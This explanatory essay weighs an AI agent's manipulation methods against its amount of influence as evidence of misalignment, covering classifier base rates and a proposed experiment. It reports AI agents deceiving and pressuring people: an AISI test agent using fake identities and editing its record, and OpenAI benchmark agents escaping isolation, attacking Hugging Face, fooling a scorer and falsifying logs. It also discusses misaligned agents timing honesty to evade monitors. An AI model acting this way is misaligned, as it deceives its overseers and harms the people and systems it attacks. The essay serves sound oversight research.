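A label identifies the tactic used but doesn't show whether it worked. Shen and colleagues tested whether existing detectors predict how far people change their minds. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden goal, either harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, or beneficial, such as pointing out cheaper options. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after 5 to 10 rounds of conversation.

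The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four earlier projects, including MentalManip, so the results don't show how a detector trained on MentalManip's film dialogues would have performed. The MentalManip label and the scores from a prompt for detecting courtroom manipulation were almost uncorrelated with the size of the belief change (−0.022 and 0.039). Only a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5 had a significant correlation, and it was weak (0.137).

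Asking models directly how far the participant's rating would move worked better. Four models were given the conversation and the participant's first rating, and their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. The comparison somewhat favors these models, because the detectors didn't have the first rating. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up, so the first rating alone may help predict the change. The predictions were also imprecise. GPT-4o's were off by about 14 points on average, although the average change was only 3.3 points.

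Shen and colleagues conclude that such detectors are "linguistic classifiers" and don't predict behaviour. They can still be used to record how an agent tries to persuade. A classifier that flagged only successful flattery would undercount how often an agent flatters. But a rise in flagged messages doesn't show that influence has risen.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose that 2% of the messages on a forum are manipulative, and that a classifier flags 85% of these and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 messages, 200 are manipulative and the classifier catches 170 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 honest messages. The share of flags that are right is

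170 / (170 + 490) = 0.26

Nearly three in four flagged messages are honest, although the classifier handles about 95% of all messages correctly.

Counting flags per agent is a slow way to tell manipulative agents from honest ones. Over 200 messages, an agent that is always honest draws about 10 flags (5% of 200). An agent that manipulates in 2% of its messages draws about 13, because the classifier catches an average of 3.4 of its 4 manipulative messages and wrongly flags 9.8 of its honest ones. But the number of flags varies by chance, and about one honest agent in five would draw 13 or more.

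With more messages, the difference becomes clear. Over 5,000 messages, the honest agent would get 250 flags on average and the manipulative one 330, while chance usually moves the honest agent's total by only about 15. This comparison works only if the classifier wrongly flags both agents' honest messages equally often. Suppose a third agent never manipulates anyone but argues forcefully and constantly cites rules, and the classifier wrongly flags 7% of its messages. It would get about 350 flags, more than the manipulative agent, and collecting more data would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

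The 5% false-alarm rate is invented, but it is realistic for a good judge. The three figures that Akbulut and colleagues report for clear cases imply that their judge wrongly flagged 4% to 5% of the clear negatives. The rate must have been lower in real conversations. The judge checked each reply for eight cues, and independent errors at that rate would have led it to flag nearly a third of innocent replies. It flagged only 8.8% of all replies when the model had no instruction to manipulate. A false-alarm rate measured on one set of texts therefore doesn't carry over to another. Before using a classifier on a forum, its operator should measure the rate on a random sample of that forum's messages.

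Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more manipulation. If the classifier in the example caught every manipulative message but still flagged 5% of honest ones, 29% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 85% but flagged only 0.5% of honest messages, 78% of its flags would be correct.

### What the text leaves out

The text of a message doesn't always show whether it is manipulative, because an agent can make a false claim in the same words whether it believes the claim or knows it is false. In 18% of the conversations in which influencers were told to persuade without fabricating, the judge found a false claim and the influencer later admitted making one. In another 38%, the judge found a false claim that the influencer didn't admit. Smith and colleagues treat the admitted claims as a lower limit on deliberate deception and the others as an upper limit on honest error.

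Influencers' admissions of falsehood also need checking. In 2,768 conversations, the influencer admitted a falsehood although the judge had flagged none. When checked, 1,973 of these admissions named no verifiably false statement.

The text also doesn't reveal hidden goals or private deals. If A's operator sells the storage that design X needs, A's benchmark post reads the same as a neutral agent's. If A and C have agreed to back each other's proposals, the forum shows only two votes. The table lists evidence from outside the message that could settle each case in the database vote.

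| What A does | What the group can read | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Posts full results | Timings and a script | Rerunning the script |
| Posts selected results | Thirteen true timings | The log of every query A ran |
| Praises B | Praise followed by a request | Reruns in which B has no vote |
| Invents a test | A claim that X passed | The test log |
| Asks D to go first | D's endorsement | A's private messages and D's record of agreeing |
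| Reminds C of a favour | The reminder | Whether A backs equally good plans from agents without a vote |
| Trades votes with C | Two votes | Their private messages, or reruns without contact between them |

Logs and documents are the most reliable help for a classifier, provided the agents can't edit them. An agent that can write to a benchmark log can make an invented test look real.

An agent's private reasoning can reveal a plan that its messages hide. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, each persuading agent writes a plan before its post. The researchers had GPT-5-mini label both with Cialdini's six principles to compare what an agent planned with what it did. People who didn't know the experimental condition judged 87.3% of the labels on the posts correct. But if developers trained agents to avoid flags on their reasoning, the agents might learn to leave manipulative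 plans out of it, and a plan with no flags would then be even weaker evidence of honesty.

The target's record provides the context for (d). If D has endorsed 48 of the last 50 proposals put to it, A's choice of D looks less like a request for a second opinion. A classifier can use the record only if its operator adds it to the judge's input.

Reruns are the most direct test of whether A's behaviour depends on what it stands to gain, but they take too many resources to do for every message. A classifier can help choose which messages to test this way. In the invented forum, an investigator who followed up only the 660 flagged messages would examine less than 7% of the total and still find 170 of the 200 manipulative ones. But the 30 missed messages may not be a random sample. If most of them are selective truths and private deals, the investigator would keep missing the same methods, so some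 investigations should start from messages that the classifier didn't flag.

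## Method and amount as evidence of misalignment

A developer who suspects that one agent in a group is misaligned can check how much influence it gains over its peers and which methods it uses. The argument that the method is the better sign has four premises:

1. *High influence has many innocent explanations.* An agent may lead its group because it is right, because it is more capable than the others, or because it is well placed, for example if it always posts first.
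2. *Legitimate aims seldom require manipulation.* An agent that wants what its users want can usually tell its peers why they should agree.
3. *Observers can detect manipulation.* They can compare a claim with a log without knowing what the agent is after.
4. *A free choice to manipulate is revealing.* An agent that deceives its peers when honest means are at hand shows what it is willing to do.

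If all four are true, high influence should be somewhat more common among misaligned agents than among aligned ones, and manipulation should be much more common. How much a developer can conclude depends on the size of these differences.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured the quantities in this example, so the figures are invented. Suppose that 5% of agents are misaligned. High influence occurs in 30% of misaligned agents and 10% of aligned ones. Repeated false claims that the agent knows to be false occur in 20% of misaligned agents and 1% of aligned ones. Then:

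P(misaligned, given high influence) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.14

P(misaligned, given repeated falsehoods) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.51

High influence is three times as likely with a misaligned agent as with an aligned one, and repeated falsehoods are 20 times as likely. These likelihood ratios account for the whole difference between 14% and 51%.

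The absence of falsehoods is much less informative, because 80% of the misaligned agents in the example don't lie repeatedly either. A clean record lowers the probability of misalignment only from 5% to about 4%. If that 80% would never lie in this setting, the developer learns no more from ten clean months than from one.

Investigating agents that lie repeatedly would also find fewer misaligned agents than investigating highly influential ones. Among 2,000 agents, 100 would be misaligned. A developer who investigated every repeated liar would examine 39 agents and find 20 of the 100. A developer who investigated every highly influential agent would examine 220 and find 30. An agent's method is therefore better evidence for judging whether that particular agent is misaligned, but not necessarily for finding all the agents that deserve a closer look.

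The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Misaligned agents that lie repeatedly | Aligned agents that lie repeatedly | Likelihood ratio | P(misaligned) after repeated falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20% | 1% | 20 | 51% |
| Aligned agents lie more often | 20% | 5% | 4 | 17% |
| Aligned agents lie almost as often as misaligned ones | 20% | 18% | 1.1 | 6% |
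| Misaligned agents are careful | 3% | 1% | 3 | 14% |
| Only 1% of agents are misaligned | 20% | 1% | 20 | 17% |

The result depends most on how often aligned agents lie, and 1% may be far too low. When Smith and colleagues told influencers to persuade without fabricating, 18% of the conversations contained a false claim that the influencer later admitted. That figure counts conversations with even one such claim, not agents that lie repeatedly, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1%. But if developers regard such models as broadly aligned, lying under pressure to persuade may be too common to be much evidence of an agent's aims.

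### Innocent reasons for high influence

The confounding is easy to see in the database vote, where agent A may win because design X is better or because D defers to everyone. It is harder to see in data from a real site. For *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, PropensityLabs used a Gemini model to judge the 1,000 most upvoted posts on MoltBook, a discussion site for AI agents, and flagged 93 for trying to gain or keep influence in ways the agents' designers hadn't intended. The 65 agents that wrote these posts were 0.52% of all agents on the site, but they had received 64% of all upvotes.

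This is weaker evidence than it looks that agents with suspect aims gain more influence. PropensityLabs judged only the top 1,000 posts, and any group of agents drawn from those would have far more upvotes than the average agent. The gap between flagged and unflagged posts is smaller but more informative, with flagged posts getting about 1.5 times as many upvotes. Even that comparison is limited, since one agent wrote 23% of the flagged posts, and a manifesto about agents governing the site may attract votes because it is entertaining.

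A developer can remove some of the confounding with reruns in which the benchmark results favour Y, or in which E posts A's messages. Suppose 15% of misaligned agents and 1% of aligned ones have influence that neither the merits of X nor the messages explain. Finding such influence would raise the probability of misalignment from 5% to 44%, close to the 51% for falsehoods. A corrected measure of the amount of influence might therefore be nearly as informative as the method. But it would take far more work than reading a log, and part of that work is finding out how A persuades people.

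### Whether legitimate aims need manipulation

An honest agent rarely needs a forged test result, a fake identity or a threat, but it may well need praise, emphasis and some salesmanship, particularly when it bargains on someone's behalf. Knowing falsehoods are therefore much stronger evidence of misalignment than everything that broader definitions call manipulative. A developer who counted every compliment as a warning sign would flag more aligned agents, which would greatly reduce the likelihood ratio.

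Even forgery has explanations other than a hidden aim, such as imitation. Language models learned from text in which people bluff, flatter and exaggerate at work, so a model may do the same in similar situations without any further goal. If training text gave every model this habit, it would appear about equally often in aligned and misaligned agents, and the likelihood ratio would fall toward 1. Developers should still correct the habit, because the agent misleads the group either way.

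Agents may also manipulate because they are under pressure. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated access to dangerous tools in 5,874 scenarios covering cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and biological and chemical security. They varied pressures such as scarce resources or the chance to gain more autonomy, and models frequently chose the high-risk tools under pressure. If agents manipulate their peers for similar reasons, the number of falsehoods they tell partly reflects how much pressure they were under, so developers should compare only agents that worked under similar pressure.

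Honest error is a third explanation, and it is the reason why the example counts only *repeated* and *knowing* falsehoods.

### Agents that only obey

An agent may also manipulate because someone told it to. The clearest evidence about this comes from *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), which measured persuasion attempts whether or not they worked. It defined an attempt as content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. The researchers chose this measure because a message that fails with one reader may succeed with another, and because testing whether people can be talked into violence would be unethical.

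Researchers instructed a model to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o played the user, who began by rating their belief in the statement at 20 or less out of 100. The conversation ran for three rounds, and GPT-4o also judged whether each of the model's messages attempted to persuade the user. The 600 statements were split evenly among six categories, which ranged from harmless facts to clearly harmful acts such as human trafficking and torture.

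Every model attempted persuasion on the harmless topics. On the clearly harmful ones, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it in about 30% of cases, while o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, nearly always refused. GPT-4o attempted it on 59 of the 100 harmful topics, but refused every time the researchers asked it for direct help with the same acts.

These attempts are weak evidence about the models' own aims, because the prompts supplied the aims. GPT-4o argued for 59 unrelated statements when asked to. The results are better evidence that its safeguards against persuasion were weaker than its safeguards against direct assistance. Fine-tuning designed to remove safeguards gave the model no new goal, but it raised GPT-4o's rate of attempts on the five kinds of harmful topic from 48–91% to 93–100%.

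In one category, Kowal and colleagues asked models to persuade users to undermine human control of AI. They acknowledge that obeying such a request differs from the covert, self-chosen persuasion that many accounts of AI risk describe. They suggest that willingness to comply may still correlate with misalignment, but nobody has shown that it does. If an instruction to deceive made 80% of misaligned agents and 60% of aligned ones lie, seeing a lie would raise the probability of misalignment in the worked example from 5% to only 6.6%.

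However, an instruction doesn't make the behaviour harmless. An agent that will deceive its peers for anyone who asks is dangerous when a bad operator uses it, even if it has no aims of its own.

### Whether observers can see the method

Kowal and colleagues also provide evidence that a judge can recognise an attempt. The judge's labels matched the majority view of three researchers in 84% of a sample chosen to include hard cases, with a kappa of 0.66. But the judge couldn't grade attempts by strength. On a 100-point scale, it did no better than chance and often chose the same few values, such as 85.

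The argument needs a judge that can tell honest attempts to persuade from dishonest ones. Classifiers are much less reliable at this than at recognising attempts, which is easy because nearly every message in a persuasive exchange is one. In the worked example, a classifier that caught 85% of the agents that lie repeatedly and wrongly flagged 3% of the others would flag 19.4% of misaligned agents and 3.8% of aligned ones. The likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to about 5, and the chance that a flagged agent is misaligned would fall from 51% to 21%.

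This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are random, but a misaligned agent may deliberately choose the methods that the classifier misses.

### What an unforced choice reveals

An agent that lies because it has no honest option shows how it behaves when cornered. Necessity can't explain the lie if the agent could have been honest. For example, an agent that could run a benchmark in ten minutes but invents a result instead has shown that it will mislead its group to save ten minutes.

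The lie shows that A is willing to deceive, but not what A's aim was. A may have invented the result to finish a task that its operator assigned. The lie fits both the hypothesis that A will cross lines for whatever goal it is given and the hypothesis that A has a hidden goal of its own. A developer should act on both possibilities.

Honest persuasion is even weaker evidence that an agent is aligned. A capable misaligned agent may gain influence honestly until it no longer needs honesty, like Gorin's liar, who gives sound advice for weeks to prepare for one enormous lie. Such an agent would also pass every test of honesty except the one in the carelessness account, since its only reason for telling the truth would be that doing so is effective.

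A simple calculation suggests that agents with more ambitious aims would wait. Suppose that a lie in today's vote is worth 2 points to A, that the group would detect it 5% of the time, and that A would then lose everything it hopes to gain later. If A's later plans are worth 10 points, the expected loss from lying is 0.5 points and A should lie. If they are worth 100 points, the expected loss is 5 points and A should stay honest. On these assumptions, lies about small matters expose agents with small or short-term aims but not the most ambitious agents, which have the most reason to be truthful. Real agents may not calculate this well, which is one reason such lies may still be a useful sign of misalignment for now.

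An agent that suspects a test has a similar reason to behave. If this reduced the rate of repeated lying among misaligned agents from 20% to 5%, observing repeated lying would raise the probability of misalignment to 21%. Suspicion can also lead an agent to lie. If it takes its situation for fiction, it may lie as an actor would, and its lies would then be weaker evidence of what it does when the consequences are real.

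### Fake identities and a maintainer who refused

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what the most capable models can do, disclosed that some agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press one of the project's human maintainers to approve the code, which the maintainer refused to do. When someone challenged the agent publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

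Someone who measured only the amount of influence over the maintainer would have recorded zero. The method was alarming by almost any account of manipulation. This is the best real example of the argument, and the case is also a rare one in which much is known about the alternatives:

- *Obedience.* Nobody told the agent to deceive. Nobody told it not to, either, because AISI hadn't thought such an instruction necessary for models with alignment training.
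- *Necessity.* In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no intended solution existed. But in others agents behaved this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.
- *A suspected test.* AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. Its evidence so far is mixed.

AISI concludes that the agent acted to complete the task its testers had assigned. The fake identities therefore show what it was willing to do for that task, but are little evidence that it had a separate goal. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access, so the case doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

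In the same test, one agent influenced others by leaving public messages that offered to collaborate on the challenge they were all working on, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. The pressure on the maintainer had failed, but later agents found and used these openly offered resources.

### How an attack spread between agents

An incident at OpenAI fits the argument less well, because agents drew each other into serious misconduct mostly by sharing information. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a benchmark in which agents try to break into test programs, and many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they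 could fool it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly joined in. An AI system labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could give each agent several labels. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as assigned by another agent, and 21 as wanting to help peers or return help. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

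Most of these agents seem not to have needed manipulation. They already wanted to pass an impossible test, and other agents offered information that seemed to help. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and it saw "peers doing it". The others' activity was visible, so nobody had to use that argument on it.

Some agents acted as recruiters and put some pressure on their peers. They looked for agents with little of their budget left and urged them to run experiments that might ruin those agents' own tasks. One message said that the target had no score left to lose, that hundreds would benefit, and that it should honour its commitment. The claim about the score rested on a belief, common on the board, that the scorer would disqualify agents that had already seen the answer by improper means. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI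 hadn't implemented that check. A judge with access to the facts would flag the message as false, but its author probably believed it, so the error looks honest. The recruiters' appeals to the group do look like peer pressure.

In this case, a developer who ranked agents by influence would have found the main coordinator of the cheating projects. That agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. The ranking alone would not have shown that anything was wrong, because a good project manager would have had similar figures. The plainest evidence was the content of the assignments. In many of them, the coordinator asked agents to find ways of tampering with their own records.

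Avoiding manipulation does not prove that an agent is aligned. An agent with access to someone's email credentials asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But the agent that cast the veto was itself taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, the dataset owner's host. It had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and one of the first ways into the company's servers.

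Agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified output. The falsifications they saw were small, and the agents meant to fool the scorer, not human readers. But anyone judging the agents by their methods would have relied on the same records.

### When the amount matters more

When a developer decides which agents to restrict, the likely damage also matters as much as the probability of misalignment. Suppose agent P lies repeatedly but sways 2% of its group's decisions, and agent Q has never lied but sways 60%. With the invented figures, P has a 51% chance of being misaligned and Q has a 14% chance. If the damage grows in proportion to the decisions an agent sways, the expected damage is about 1.0 for P (0.51 × 2) and 8.4 for Q (0.14 × 60). Q therefore deserves more attention, although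 P is more likely to be misaligned.

Dominance won honestly can harm a group even when the dominant agent is perfectly aligned. If five agents each pick the better database design 70% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. If four of them instead follow the dominant agent, A, the group is right only 70% of the time. Any flaw in A's judgement then affects every group decision, including any fault its developer introduces in a later update.

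This seems to be a point about how to limit damage, and it leaves the argument about evidence intact. The method an agent uses to gain influence can be the better evidence about its aims, while the amount it gains remains the better guide to how closely to watch it. An agent that gains a great deal of influence honestly is a good candidate for limits that don't depend on suspicion.

### What research has compared so far

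No published study appears to have tested whether the method or the amount better predicts misalignment in agents whose aims are known, so the claim that method is the better sign remains untested. The nearest thing to a direct comparison comes from models that researchers trained to win over simulated audiences. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) gives the following results:

| What training rewarded | Gain in influence | Accompanying change in method |
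|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media engagement | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The method changed proportionally more than the amount in every case. This suggests that monitoring methods might reveal the effects of such training sooner than monitoring results. But the percentages have different bases. A rise in disinformation from 1% to 2.9% of posts and a rise from 20% to 58% are both increases of about 189%, but one would be much harder to detect than the other.

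More importantly, the experiment has no measure of misalignment apart from the deceptive content itself, so it can't show that deception predicts some further fault, such as a hidden goal. Nor does it show that deception caused the gains, and Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues didn't consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The experiment does show that rewarding models for how much influence they gain can make their methods worse, even when nobody asks for deception.

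### An experiment that would test the claim

A proper test needs agents whose aims the experimenters know, and the only practical way to know them is to create them. Researchers could take an open model and train four sets of copies:

- *Controls*, trained on the same amount of ordinary text.
- *Partisans*, trained to favour the vendor of design X without saying so.
- *Patient partisans*, which receive the same training and are then trained never to state a falsehood.
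- *Vote-winners*, trained only on whether other agents end up agreeing with them.

Each copy would then take part in many versions of the database vote, which would differ in three ways. The instructions would tell the copy to help the group choose well, to argue for X, to argue for X without saying anything false, or to win by any means. The other agents' ability to catch false claims would also vary. In half of the runs they couldn't open the test log, so an invented result would usually win, and in the other half they would rerun every test. Finally, the experimenters would vary which design is better, for a total of 16 conditions.

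The copy would always have an honest option. It could run a real benchmark, though this might take ten steps while inventing results takes one. When X is the better design, the real results would usually win the vote. When Y is better, a copy instructed to argue for X could present X's real strengths and accept that it may lose. Without an honest option, a lie would show only that the experimenters had left no alternative. In some runs, they could add time pressure or a hint that someone is reading the log, to see whether agents behave better when they suspect a test.

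Judges who don't know which training a copy received would score both the method and the amount of its influence. They would measure the amount as the difference between the votes for X with the copy present and the votes for X in otherwise identical runs without it. To score the method, they would count the copy's claims that are inconsistent with the logs and look at its answers to the same questions in a fresh conversation where nothing is at stake.

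The pattern of false claims across conditions would help to separate the explanations that a single lie leaves open.

| Source of the false claims | Effect of the instructions | Effect of falsehood paying | Design the false claims favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | More errors under pressure to persuade | None | Either, when the copy has no side to argue |
| Obedience | Lies mostly when told to win by any means | Small | The one it was told to support |
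| Copied habit | Some, if instructions resemble a sales pitch | None | The one it was told to support |
| An aim of its own | Lies even when told to help the group choose well | Large | X, whichever design is better |

Only the last pattern would be good evidence of misalignment in the sense of a hidden aim. If partisans showed it and controls didn't, the falsehoods would be evidence of such an aim, as the argument claims. If controls lied almost as often as partisans, the likelihood ratio would be near 1 and the argument would fail for models of this kind.

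The experimenters should report how often each sign occurs in each set of copies, not just one overall score. Using the figures of the worked example, suppose someone has to pick out the misaligned agent from one misaligned and one aligned agent, and tosses a coin when the sign doesn't distinguish them. They would be right 60% of the time using high influence and 59.5% of the time using repeated falsehoods. This score would rate the two signs as nearly equal, even though one is much stronger evidence when it appears.

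The number of separately trained copies matters more than the number of conversations, because a thousand conversations with one copy reveal little about how the next would behave. The rate of repeated lying among controls needs the most careful measurement. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 100 controls would contain at most one that lied repeatedly about 4% of the time. For a sample of 20, this would happen about 74% of the time, so it could hardly distinguish a rate of 5% from the 1% that the argument's strength depends on.

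The patient partisans are the hardest test of method as evidence of misalignment. Unless their training in honesty fails, their methods will look like those of the controls, and only the amount of influence, or its persistence when Y is the better design, could distinguish them. They would still be a crude substitute for an agent that acquired its aims by accident and chose when to be honest. A result in favour of method would therefore apply with most confidence to agents that lie carelessly or for small gains.
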